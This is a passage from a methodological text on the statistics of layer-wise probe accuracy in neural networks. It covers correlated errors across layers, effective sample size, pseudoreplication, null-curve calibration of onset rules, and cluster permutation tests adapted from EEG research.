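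Layers that are far apart can differ a great deal. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used the hidden states at one layer to find a text's ten nearest neighbours among 2,048 web texts. For one text about ice climbing, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common. Llama's layer 10 shared seven of its ten neighbours with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from another company.

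That result comes from a single text, but the pattern held more widely. Across 24 models, layers tended to agree most with layers at a similar relative depth in other models, which would not happen if all of a model's layers arranged the texts the same way. The two studies are compatible if hidden states change a little at each layer and the changes add up. It is then reasonable to expect probe errors to be strongly correlated between neighbouring layers and less so between distant ones.

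### Sampling error, signal and the single model

The accuracy measured at layer $\ell$ has two parts:

$$M_\ell = \mu_\ell + e_\ell$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is the accuracy the trained probe would have on an unlimited supply of similar items, and $e_\ell$ is the error due to the particular test set. Either part can make a depth curve look smooth.

The sampling errors $e_\ell$ are correlated across layers, so an easy set of test statements makes the whole curve too high and a hard set makes it too low. A test set can also, by chance, push several neighbouring layers above the level together, creating a false onset.

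A smooth signal means that $\mu_\ell$ itself changes gradually with depth, so the shape stays the same when the test items change. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), which studies whether probes can detect that a model has seen benchmark questions in training, includes a simulation in which a difference in wording between two sets of texts enters at the embedding and later layers add noise to it. Probe accuracy falls from 0.754 at the embedding to 0.657 at the last layer. The decline is a real property of the simulated network, and we would only measure it more precisely with a larger test set.

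The average accuracy over layers describes only the model that was probed. Suppose this average varies between similar models with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the test set adds an error of 0.02. If we use one model's average to estimate the mean for similar models, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.02^2}$, or 0.054. With a hundred times as many test items, the test-set error falls to 0.002, but the total is still 0.050. Probing more layers doesn't reduce the 0.05 either, and we can't estimate it from one model's data.

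### The error of an average over layers

Suppose the accuracies at $L$ layers all have the same sampling variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between the errors of two different layers is $\bar\rho$. The variance of their mean is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar M) = \frac{\sigma^2}{L}\left[1 + (L-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

The term in brackets is the design effect, a measure from survey research of the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests whose prompts are variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$, so the test is only as precise as one with 29% as many independent prompts.

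Dividing the number of layers by the design effect gives the effective number of layers, which is how many independent measurements would give an equally precise average:

$$L_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1 + (L-1)\bar\rho}$$

If every pair among 32 layers had a correlation of 0.9, the effective number of independent layers would be 32/28.9, or about 1.1. Adding more layers with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.9.

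Equal correlation is probably too pessimistic, because distant layers differ more than neighbouring ones. A common alternative is to assume that the correlation between layers $k$ apart is $r^k$. There are $L-k$ pairs of layers at distance $k$, so the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar M) = \frac{\sigma^2}{L}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{L}\right) r^k\right]$$

and for $r$ below 1 the term in brackets simplifies to

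$$\frac{1+r}{1-r} - \frac{2r\,(1-r^L)}{L\,(1-r)^2}$$

If a model has 32 layers and the true probe accuracy is 0.75 at every layer, the standard error at one layer with 200 test items is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/200}$, or 0.031. Treating the layers as independent would give a standard error of $0.031/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.005, for the mean. If neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 13.6, the effective number of layers is about 2.4, and the correct standard error is about 0.020. The 95% interval is then 0.75 ± 0.04 instead of 0.75 ± 0.01.

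The result depends heavily on the neighbour correlation:

| Neighbour correlation $r$ | Effective number of layers (out of 32) | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.020 |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 0.029 |

These figures may still be too optimistic, because they assume that the correlation between layers, $r^k$, falls almost to zero for distant layers. If some items are ambiguous or have wrong labels, probes at all depths will tend to miss them, and the correlation will level off above zero. If the correlation is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9^k$, which levels off at 0.2, the effective number falls from 2.4 to 1.9.

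The effective number describes only the precision of an average. Kaur warns against treating an effective sample size as a real count in an exact binomial interval. For the same reason, a researcher shouldn't run a t-test that treats the layers as 2.4 observations.

### Estimating the correlation

A researcher can estimate the correlation from the existing probe results, using a table with one row per test item and one column per layer. Each cell is 1 if that layer's probe was right on that item and 0 if it was wrong.

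1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. If the items come in groups, such as several statements about the same city, draw whole groups.
2. Compute the accuracy of every layer on those same rows, which gives a new depth curve.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Calculate the correlation between each pair of layers across the resampled curves.

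This method, called a bootstrap, uses the standard deviation of the resampled curves' averages to estimate the standard error of the mean, without assuming that the correlation follows $r^k$. Each draw of rows must apply to every layer, because drawing different rows for each layer would make the errors independent and hide the correlation.

When the probes are fixed and the items are unrelated, there is a shortcut. The correlation between the errors of layers $a$ and $b$ is the correlation between their two columns of ones and zeros:

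$$\rho_{ab} = \frac{q_{ab} - M_a M_b}{\sqrt{M_a(1-M_a)\,M_b(1-M_b)}}$$

where $q_{ab}$ is the share of items that both probes classify correctly. If both have an accuracy of 0.75 on 200 items, a correlation of 0.9 means that exactly one of them is right on only 7 or 8 items. If their errors were independent, this would happen on about 75. Resampling is still necessary for grouped items and for AUROC, which is not an average of right and wrong answers.

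Resampling only the test items leaves out another source of error, because a different training set would have produced different probes. Braun compared a bootstrap of this kind with a label-shuffling test that refits the probe every time. On simulated data with no real effect, the bootstrap gave a false positive between 3.0% and 8.7% of the time, and the shuffling test between 2.0% and 2.5%. To include the variation from training in the bootstrap, a researcher can also resample the training items and retrain the probes at every layer on the same draw. They should separate the training and test items before resampling, or copies of one item could end up in both sets.

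Omitting a source of variance can change a conclusion. Braun's one significant result on real models had a p-value of 0.0075, but the test left out the uncertainty in an estimated baseline. Including it raised the p-value to 0.0745.

The autocorrelation of the measured curve, which is the correlation between each layer's accuracy and the next layer's, mixes the smooth signal with the sampling error. The invented 16-layer curve has an autocorrelation of 0.83. If those same accuracies came from 200,000 items instead of 200, they would have almost no sampling error, but the autocorrelation would still be 0.83.

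Autocorrelation can also be far lower than the correlation between layers' errors. If the true accuracy is the same at every layer and every pair of layers has an error correlation of 0.9, most of the error is a shift that raises or lowers the whole curve. The autocorrelation calculation subtracts the curve's average, which removes that shift and leaves independent noise. The result is therefore close to zero instead of 0.9.

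Similarity between hidden states also cannot replace a measure of how similar the probes' mistakes are. Gahtan and colleagues put the average CKA at each distance into the formula for correlated layers, in place of $r^k$, and call the result effective depth. It ranges from 1.08 to 2.30 across their sixteen models. For Llama-3.1-8B it is about 1.5 with trained weights and 1.1 with random ones, so the architecture accounts for most of the similarity. Gahtan and colleagues caution that these values are not literal effective sample sizes. CKA mostly reflects the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and a probe may depend on a direction in which they vary very little. Two layers can therefore have a high CKA while their probes make quite different mistakes.

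### Do separately trained probes add information?

Although the layers are not independent replicates, 32 probes provide more information than one, because each has its own weights and is trained on different hidden states. In the worked example, two layers ten apart have an error correlation of $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35, and exactly one of their probes is right on about 49 of the 200 items. Averaging all the layers reduces the standard error from 0.031 to 0.020.

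Averaging over all 32 layers reduces the standard error as much as increasing the test set at a single layer from 200 items to about 470. The other 31 layers therefore add as much precision as about 270 extra items. Treating the layers as independent would count the 6,400 predictions as if they came from 6,400 different items. Actually scoring every layer on 6,400 different items would reduce the standard error of the mean to about 0.0035.

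Probes at different layers are also less independent than their separate weights suggest, because they are normally trained on the same items. If those items contain a misleading pattern, such as more true statements about large cities than about small ones, probes at many layers can learn it.

The additional layers mostly provide information about depth, and the correlation between layers is useful here. When the errors of two neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.9, much of the error cancels in the difference between their accuracies. The standard error of that difference is $0.031 \times \sqrt{2(1-0.9)}$, or 0.014, compared with 0.043 if the errors were independent. The same test set can therefore locate a rise between two layers quite precisely, even though the height of the whole curve remains uncertain.

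### Pseudoreplication and the unit of replication

In ecology, counting repeated measurements of one thing as if they were separate cases is called pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for an effect with an error term that doesn't suit the hypothesis. Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found it in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

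In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves in a lake decompose at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres, and places eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags can show that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths do, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments, so the researcher needs more locations at each depth.

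Comparing one base model with one instruction-tuned model has the same problem, with layers corresponding to the bags and models to the spots. Treating 32 layers from each model as 64 observations can't show that instruction tuning makes truth easier to decode, since two base models might differ just as much. The layers within each model also aren't independent, because they share test items. *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (Hurlbert, 1993) lists three common errors, including temporal pseudoreplication, which is treating successive measurements of the same unit as separate replicates. Treating layers as replicates is a close parallel, with depth in place of time.

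The concept of pseudoreplication has critics. Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worry comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence. In a reply to another critic twenty years after the original paper, Hurlbert also pointed out that valid tests exist for certain experiments without replicated treatments. The case against counting layers as independent replicates doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because we can measure the correlation between the layers' errors, and the formula for the variance of a mean applies whether or not we call the mistake pseudoreplication.

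Which units a study needs depends on its claim. The unit of replication is whatever the researcher would have to sample afresh for the result to count as repeated:

| Claim | Unit of replication |
|---|---|
| This probe works on new city statements in this model | Test item, or city if there are several statements per city |
| Truth is decodable in this model across many topics | Topic |
| This training recipe produces models in which truth is decodable | Training run |
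| Instruction-tuned models differ from base models | Model |

The table does not include layers because sampling a new layer would not replicate any of these results. The researcher has usually measured every layer in the model, so there are no others to sample.

Kaur discusses the same issue in safety testing. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last response, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first. The layers of a model are also steps in one process, so they don't count as separate trials.

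The choice of unit can greatly change a p-value. Wolfram and Schein tested, for every pair of models, whether layers at corresponding depths were more similar than other layers. With a t-test that treated every pair of layers as independent, the largest p-value across model pairs was 0.0000008. With a bootstrap that kept blocks of five neighbouring layers together, it was 0.0048. Their conclusion still held because the effect was strong, but a conclusion based on a weaker effect might not have.

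Some probing studies avoid treating layers as independent replicates. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) counts the layers at which an effect appears but treats the count as descriptive, because adjacent layers are not independent observations. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses the model as the unit of analysis. Each prompt contains several obligations, then distracting text, then a question about one of the obligations. The study tests whether a probe can recover the right answer on trials where the model answered wrongly. Across 14 models, the probe beat the baseline by an average of 19.6 points, with a 95% interval of 10.1 to 29.6 from resampling whole models. Each model had tens of layers and 200 test trials, but the interval is almost 20 points wide, partly because there are only 14 models and partly because accurate models give few wrong answers to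 test.

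## Setting an onset rule when neighbouring layers are correlated

A persistence rule that requires three layers in a row above a threshold would be strict if the layers were independent. Suppose the probes have learned nothing and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Three particular layers would then all pass with a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A 48-layer model has 46 places where a run of three could start, but the chance of a false run anywhere in it would be only about 0.5%.

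Correlation between neighbouring layers makes runs of chance passes far more common. Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of passing by chance, and the scores of neighbouring layers are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. If one layer passes by chance, the next also passes about 64% of the time. Three given consecutive layers all pass about 2.2% of the time, nearly 180 times the rate for independent layers.

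Rahimimovassagh and colleagues measured how often false runs occur in Boltz-1, a protein-structure model whose 48 blocks they probed for binding pockets. They trained and tested probes on shuffled labels to produce 100 null depth curves, so any onset in these curves is false. The table compares the share of null curves with an onset to the share expected if layers were independent. The ranges cover their four groups of proteins.

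| Layers in a row above the threshold | Independent layers (calculated) | Null curves from Boltz-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 68–71% |
| 2 | 11% | 22–32% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 12–17% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 5–9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4–7% |
| 7 | below 0.001% | 2–4% |

Layers that pass the threshold by chance tend to be next to each other. As a result, fewer of the real null curves have at least one layer above the threshold than independence would predict, but runs of two or more are much more common than predicted, and runs of three are more than 20 times as common.

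These percentages come from one protein model and will differ in a language model. The argument still applies because a language model's layers, like the blocks of Boltz-1, each add an update to the previous state, so neighbouring probes tend to fit the same accidental patterns.

### A false onset nineteen stages early

Null curves show how often a rule reports an onset when there is none, but not whether it locates a real one correctly. Nobody knows the true onset in a trained model, so Rahimimovassagh and colleagues built synthetic data in which they could choose it. They generated 200 artificial proteins of 40 to 90 residues (the units of a protein chain) and labelled about 12% of the residues as pocket. Each residue had a state of 32 numbers at each of 65 stages, which stand in for layers. Before the chosen onset, the states were only noise. From the onset on, they added a signal that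 had a fixed direction and grew smoothly with depth.

The noise at each stage was partly carried over from the stage before:

$$\epsilon_\ell = \rho\,\epsilon_{\ell-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta_\ell$$

Here $\eta_\ell$ is fresh noise and $\rho$, the correlation between neighbouring stages, is either 0 or 0.9. The table gives the onset under each rule, followed by a 95% interval from resampling the proteins.

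| Signal | True onset | ρ = 0, three in a row | ρ = 0.9, three in a row | ρ = 0.9, five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 20 (14 to 20) | 20 (0 to 21) | 20 (20 to 21) |
| Strong and early | 5 | 5 (5 to 5) | 5 (0 to 5) | 5 (1 to 5) |
| Weak | 20 | 22 (0 to 23) | 1 (0 to 22) | 20 (0 to 22) |
| None | none | none | none | none |

When the stages were correlated, the three-stage rule put the weak signal's onset at stage 1, nineteen stages too early. Scores on that curve ranged only from 0.122 to 0.164, so a small upward drift in the noise was enough to lift three neighbouring stages above the 0.132 threshold. When the stages were independent, the same rule put the onset two stages too late.

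Requiring five stages gave the correct onset, stage 20, but this was partly luck, because the interval for the weak signal is at least 22 stages wide under every rule. Every resample produced an onset, so checking only that the rule always returned an answer would not have revealed the problem. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend treating an onset with such a wide interval as unresolved.

The paper gives one result for each combination and doesn't say how many random seeds it used, so the nineteen-stage error is an example of what can happen, not an average. The synthetic results also cover only runs of three and five. The null curves from Boltz-1 are better evidence that three is too short, but the rates for four and five layers are hard to tell apart because, with 100 curves, a rate near 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

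### Calibrating the rule on null curves

The method can be adapted to a language model as follows.

1. Shuffle the labels within each unit. For the city statements, this means shuffling "true" and "false" among the sentences about Toronto, then among those about Chicago, and so on.
2. Train and test a probe at every layer using this one shuffle, with the same data split and tuning as for the real labels. The scores form one null curve.
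3. Repeat with $B$ different shuffles.
4. At each layer, sort the $B$ null scores from lowest to highest and use the $k$-th as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(B+1) \rceil$$

5. Compare each null curve with thresholds recomputed from the other $B-1$ curves. Count how many curves produce an onset with a run of one layer, two layers, three layers and so on, and choose the shortest run for which the share is at most 5%.
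6. Apply the rule to the real curve, using thresholds from all $B$ null curves.

With $B = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 96, and a new null score exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5/101. Step 5 leaves out the curve under test because including it would help raise the threshold it is tested against, making the false-alarm rate look too low.

Using the same shuffle at every layer is essential, because fresh shuffles would give neighbouring probes different accidental patterns to fit and make their scores nearly independent. The audit in step 5 would then show a false-alarm rate of around 0.5% for three in a row, and the researcher would approve a rule that fails on real curves.

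Shuffling labels within units keeps each unit's share of positive labels the same, so every protein in the protein study kept its number of pocket residues. Shuffling across proteins would have changed those numbers, which would have reduced scores on the null task and set the threshold too low. If all the items in a unit have the same label, shuffling within it changes nothing, so the researcher has to reassign the labels of whole units.

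Rahimimovassagh and colleagues fixed the run length at five on the synthetic data, then used the null curves only as a check. Researchers can also choose the run length from the null curves, provided they do so before looking at the real curve. If they estimate the false-alarm rate from the same null curves, the estimate will be slightly too low, but they can avoid this by using a second batch of null curves for the estimate. For a 32-layer model, 100 shuffles require 3,200 extra probes but no extra passes through the language model.

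Copying the number five from the protein study would miss the point of calibrating. If null scores in a 48-layer model had a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, falling off as $0.9^k$ with distance, more than one null curve in ten would contain a run of five. Scores in Boltz-1 are presumably less correlated than that. (The 0.9 in the synthetic data was the correlation of the noise in the states, not of the probe scores.)

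The null level also needs measuring. In Boltz-1, the threshold varied by only about 0.003 across the 48 blocks within each group, so a single value would have worked nearly as well. But the threshold was about 0.016 above the score of a random ranking, so using the random-ranking score would have been too lenient. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, reports a shuffled-label score near 0.58 in one control experiment, instead of the chance level of 0.50. A threshold of 0.56, calculated from that chance level and 200 test items, would have been below the typical null score there.

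### What a longer run costs

Five layers are 16% of a 32-layer model and 28% of an 18-layer one. In the 32-layer model, the latest possible onset is layer 28, and the rule misses a concept that is decodable in only four layers. The rule also requires a probe at every layer, because probing only some layers leaves the ones between them untested.

A higher threshold can replace a longer run of consecutive layers. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly as they follow a chain of links. It puts the onset at the first depth where probe accuracy exceeds shuffled-label accuracy by at least 0.5. With 1,000 held-out prompts, the standard error of that difference is at most about 0.02, so a depth could not pass by chance. The Qwen2.5 study's two-consecutive rule is also less risky than the table of false-alarm rates suggests, because its threshold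 of 0.65 AUROC is well above chance.

The null curves can also provide a single threshold for the whole model. For each null curve, the researcher records the highest score at any layer, then takes the 95th percentile of those maxima. Only about 5% of null curves exceed this threshold at any layer, so one passing layer is enough to mark onset. With 200 balanced test items and 32 layers, the threshold would be between 0.56, the single-layer level, and about 0.60, the Bonferroni level. It suits signals that may occupy only a few layers, but it will miss weak signals that a rule requiring a long run of passing layers would detect.

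If the real curve is already above the threshold at the first layer, the onset can't be resolved, because the information may have been present before the first measurement. This happened for all four protein groups in Boltz-1, so Rahimimovassagh and colleagues compared the groups by $\ell_{90}$, the depth at which 90% of the gain had accumulated.

Language-model probes will often have the same problem. If the curve starts from the embedding output at a final full stop, its first point is at chance. But the onset may then only mark where attention first brings in the other words, as it probably did for the ambition probes.

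Null curves, which come from shuffled labels, can't calibrate a fixed threshold such as 0.70. They stay near chance, while the layers most likely to cause a false onset have a true accuracy just below the threshold. They also can't calibrate a margin over a text classifier, because shuffling the labels removes the classifier's ability to predict them from the words. For both rules, the researcher can resample the test items, using the same draw for every layer and for the text classifier, and apply the whole rule to each resampled curve to get a range of onsets.

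### Cluster tests from brain recording

Brain researchers face the same problem with EEG and MEG. These methods record the brain's electrical and magnetic activity hundreds of times a second, and signals at neighbouring time points are correlated. In 1991, Guthrie and Buchwald proposed comparing the longest run of significant time points with a critical length, which depends on the correlation and the number of time points.

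*Statistically comparing EEG/MEG waveforms through successive significant univariate tests* (Piai, Dahlslätt and Maris) surveyed 58 studies that used this method. The critical run ranged from 4 to 30 time points, with 11 the most common, but only 10% of the studies reported calculating the correlation. The paper also tested error rates on EEG data from 14 people reading the same kind of sentence, splitting the trials at random so that there was no true difference. False alarms increased with shorter critical runs, smoother signals and longer recordings. By the same logic, a model that has more layers, or whose neighbouring layers are more similar, needs a longer run.

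The cluster-based permutation test avoids the need for a critical length. Maris and Oostenveld (2007), in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, described it for comparing brain signals in two experimental conditions. With null curves available, a version for probe accuracy works as follows:

1. Mark every layer that exceeds a threshold and group neighbouring marked layers into clusters.
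2. Add up the accuracy above chance within each cluster and record the largest sum.
3. Do the same for every null curve.
4. Calculate the p-value as $(m+1)/(B+1)$, where $m$ is the number of null curves whose largest sum is at least as big as the real one.

The threshold in step 1 doesn't affect the false-alarm rate, because the null curves have to meet the same threshold. But it does affect what the test can find, and Maris and Oostenveld point out that a high threshold misses effects that are weak but long-lasting.

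Researchers also use cluster tests on brain decoding curves, which plot the accuracy of classifiers trained at successive time points. These curves are the closest counterpart to depth curves. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* tested them against 50% accuracy by subtracting 50% from each participant's time course and randomly flipping the sign of whole time courses in 1,000 permutations. This method needs several participants, and a single language model counts as only one, so a study of one model has to shuffle labels instead.

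A significant cluster test doesn't establish where an effect starts or ends, though Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) warned in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect* that researchers often conclude that it does. The test gives one p-value for the whole cluster, and its null hypothesis is that there is no effect anywhere. With a threshold of 0.60, the cluster in the invented 16-layer curve runs from layer 3 to layer 16 and has a sum of 3.95. Layer 3 contributes only 0.11 of that sum, so removing it would hardly change the p-value.

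*How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test*, a guide from FieldTrip, a software package for analysing brain recordings, advises against reporting "a significant cluster" between two time points. The equivalent for probing would be to report that the curve differs from its shuffled-label curves ($p < 0.05$), and then describe where the difference was largest. A researcher who chose layers 8 to 14 in advance and tested only those could claim a difference within that range, but not that the range contains the whole effect.

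Piai and colleagues make the same criticism of tests based on runs. To support a claim about an onset, a test must control the chance of declaring one too early, and neither kind of test does. This problem only partly affects the calibrated rule for depth curves. If a concept becomes decodable at layer 20, a false run that lies entirely in layers 1 to 19 is no more likely than one in a null curve. But if layers 18 and 19 exceed the threshold by chance, the real signal from layer 20 onward completes the run, and the rule places the onset at layer 18. The rule can therefore place the onset a few layers early more often than the audited rate suggests.

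### How late calibrated onsets can be

Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, compared several methods on simulated EEG data with a known onset. This is the work that Rahimimovassagh and colleagues cite on the bias of first crossings. Each simulation compared 50 trials of noise with 50 trials of noise plus a signal. The signal started at 160 milliseconds and peaked at 250. Four of the six methods performed as follows over 10,000 simulations:

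| Method | Median delay (ms) | Average absolute error (ms) | Onsets before the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | 24 | 24.8 | 5.6% |
| Cluster test | 34 | 34 | 0.3% |
| Threshold from the maximum of each null curve | 44 | 45.8 | 1.5% |
| False discovery rate correction | 22 | 48.6 | 32.3% |

False discovery rate correction (here the standard Benjamini–Hochberg version) limits the expected share of false positives among the time points declared significant. It had the smallest median delay, but nearly a third of its onsets were too early, so it is a poor choice for estimating onsets even though it provides a p-value at every time point.

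All the methods were typically late, whereas the uncalibrated rule in the synthetic protein data was far too early. These results are compatible because, when false alarms are common, noise can produce an onset almost anywhere before the true one. Methods that keep false alarms rare mainly err by missing the start of a gradually growing signal, where it is weakest. The cluster test's delay of 34 milliseconds is more than a third of the time the signal took to reach its peak.

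A larger sample shortens the delay. With 150 trials per condition, the cluster test's bias fell to 18 milliseconds. According to FieldTrip, this is because the test statistic for a given difference between conditions increases with the square root of the number of trials, so a growing effect crosses the threshold earlier. Adding test items has the same effect on a depth curve, which is a good reason to report the number of items next to the onset.

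### Looking for the change itself

Rousselet has a more basic objection to all methods that test each point separately. An onset is a change from no effect to an effect, but these methods never test that change. One layer can fail the test and the next can pass it even when the difference between them is not significant.

Change-point detection looks for the change directly. The algorithm Rousselet used, binary segmentation, finds the point that best divides a series into two parts with different means and variances, then repeats the search within each part. On the invented curve, a simplified version that allows one change in the mean puts the best division between layers 6 and 7, with a total squared error of 0.0539. Dividing between layers 7 and 8 is almost as good, at 0.0548. This gives an onset of layer 7 or 8 without having to choose an accuracy level.

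Fitting two flat segments to a gradual climb puts the change point near the middle of the climb, not at its start. Rousselet also warns that the change-point algorithm can return spurious onsets when there is no effect. One remedy is to use the null curves first to test for a signal, for example with the maximum threshold, and look for a change point only if a signal is present.

Change-point detection performed best overall in Rousselet's simulations, but those had 251 time points and a clear effect. A language model may have only 32 layers, which leaves few points on either side of the change. The simulations would be worth repeating with curves of that length and realistic correlations between layers before anyone relies on the method for layer-wise data.

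Often the most secure claim is that accuracy rose between two layers chosen in advance. In the invented curve, accuracy is 0.66 at layer 4 and 0.81 at layer 8, a difference of 30 statements out of 200. If exactly one of the two probes was right on 60 statements, the standard error of that difference is about 7.4 statements, so the rise is about four standard errors. This is strong evidence that accuracy improved between layers 4 and 8, though the layer where the improvement began remains uncertain.

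## Summarising the layers of one model

Papers usually summarise how probe accuracy varies across layers in a single statement, such as an average over layers, a claim that some layer beats chance, a best layer, or a trend with depth. Each of these has a valid form, in which the uncertainty is calculated from the test items rather than the number of layers.

### The average over a fixed window

The average accuracy over a set of layers $W$ is

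$$\bar M_W = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{\ell \in W} M_\ell$$

where $|W|$ is the number of layers in the set. The researcher should fix $W$ before seeing the results, because a window placed around the high part of the curve guarantees a high average. Over its formed region at a level of 0.80 (layers 8 to 14), the invented 16-layer curve averages 0.86, and the average could not have been below 0.80. Over all 16 layers it is 0.76. A fixed window from 0.40 to 0.80 of relative depth covers layers 7 to 12 and gives 0.845.

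The standard error of this average doesn't require an estimate of the correlation between layers. Each test item $i$ gets one score, the share of the window's probes that classify it correctly:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{\ell \in W} c_{i\ell}$$

Here $c_{i\ell}$ is 1 if the probe at layer $\ell$ is right on item $i$ and 0 if it is wrong. A statement that five of the six probes get right scores 0.83. The mean of these scores equals the window average, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of items. Each item contributes one score, so the layers are not counted as extra data. With 200 statements and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring layers' errors, the standard error for the invented curve would be about 0.023, compared with 0.010 if the six layers were treated as independent.

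The shortcut fails for AUROC, which isn't an average over items, and for grouped items. In those cases the researcher can bootstrap whole curves, as when estimating the correlation between layers, and average each resampled curve over the window. The interval is the middle 95% of these averages. Averaging the upper and lower limits of the layers' separate intervals treats the layers' errors as perfectly correlated, which usually makes the interval too wide.

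Yi-Long Lu used a window of this kind in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, which tests whether a probe for correct answers detects correctness itself or the model's own judgement of its answer. For each question, Lu sampled eight answers, kept one right and one wrong, and asked the model whether each was correct. Correctness and the model's judgement usually agree, so the informative cases are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

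Lu fitted two directions in the hidden states, one for correctness and one for self-judgement, using either mathematics problems or questions about film casts, then tested both on the conflict cases from the other subject. In each of 1,000 resamples, Lu drew new sets of training and test questions, refitted both directions at every layer and averaged the AUROCs over the window from 0.40 to 0.80 of depth. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, this window covers layers 11 to 21, counting from 0.

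For Qwen2.5-7B, with directions fitted on mathematics and tested on films, the self-judgement direction had an AUROC of 0.750 (95% interval 0.715 to 0.782). The correctness direction had an AUROC of 0.300 (0.263 to 0.339), so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the self-judgement direction was above chance and the correctness direction had an AUROC below 0.5, although one of the correctness direction's intervals included 0.5.

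The bands around Lu's layer-by-layer curves are less complete, because they keep the directions fixed and resample only the test questions.

Lu also reports that the self-judgement direction had the higher AUROC in 255 of 280 combinations of layer, model and subject, and that the interval for the difference was above zero in 192 of them. Lu treats these counts as descriptive only and bases the conclusions on the window averages.

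A window average depends on where the window lies. Moving the window to 0.30–0.70 on the invented curve lowers the average from 0.845 to 0.80. The average also hides the curve's shape, since a flat curve at 0.75 has the same average as one that jumps from 0.50 to 1.00 halfway through the window. Both are reasons to plot the whole curve next to the average.

### Whether any layer is above chance

The highest of 32 scores will often look impressive even when none of the probes has learned anything. The maximum-statistic test allows for this by turning the null maxima, which can also set an onset threshold, into a $p$-value:

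$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \max_\ell M_\ell^{(b)} \ge \max_\ell M_\ell\}}{B+1}$$

$M_\ell^{(b)}$ is the score at layer $\ell$ on null curve $b$, and $B$ is the number of null curves. If 4 of 999 null curves have a maximum at least as high as the real curve's, $p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

Each null curve again needs the same shuffle at every layer. Using a different shuffle at each layer makes a persistence rule too lenient, but it makes this test too strict, because the highest of 32 nearly independent scores tends to be higher than the highest of 32 correlated ones.

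Null scores may also vary more at some layers than at others, in which case the noisiest layers would determine most of the maxima. A remedy is to standardise each score before taking the maximum:

$$T = \max_\ell \frac{M_\ell - m_\ell}{\tau_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ and $\tau_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the null scores at that layer.

This test counts any layer whose score exceeds the 95th percentile of the null maxima as above chance, so it supports claims about individual layers, which a cluster test does not.

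Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied the maximum statistic to the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. Robbani used interventions rather than probes to test whether a demographic description in the prompt, such as an age group and a political party, affects the model's predicted answers to opinion-survey questions. One layer at a time, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 attention heads at the description with those from a prompt about another group, then measured how far the predicted answers moved towards that group's real survey answers.

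Each type of description had 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions per pair, or 240 items. Questions within a pair share the same two descriptions, so Robbani treated the pair as the unit. The test flips the signs of the pairs' effects in every possible combination and records the largest test statistic over the layers each time. The results below are corrected for the search over 32 layers in both columns:

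| Description | $p$ with 240 items as units | $p$ with 12 pairs as units |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.122 |
| Age and party | 0.015 | 0.266 |
| Religion and party | 0.036 | 0.210 |
| Education and income | 0.143 | 0.822 |
| Race and party | 0.177 | 0.524 |

Four types pass when items are the units, but none passes when pairs are the units. Correcting for the number of layers therefore doesn't protect against counting related items as independent. The null results are weak evidence that the descriptions have no effect, because 12 pairs give the test little power. Robbani notes that a follow-up would need more pairs rather than more questions.

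The race-and-ideology result also shows that searching across layers makes an effect harder to establish. Its largest effect was at layer 11, which Robbani had already singled out in an earlier analysis of the hidden states. The effect has a $p$ of 0.0020 when tested at that layer alone, compared with 0.066 after allowing for all 32 layers. A researcher with a good reason to expect an effect at one layer should therefore name that layer in advance.

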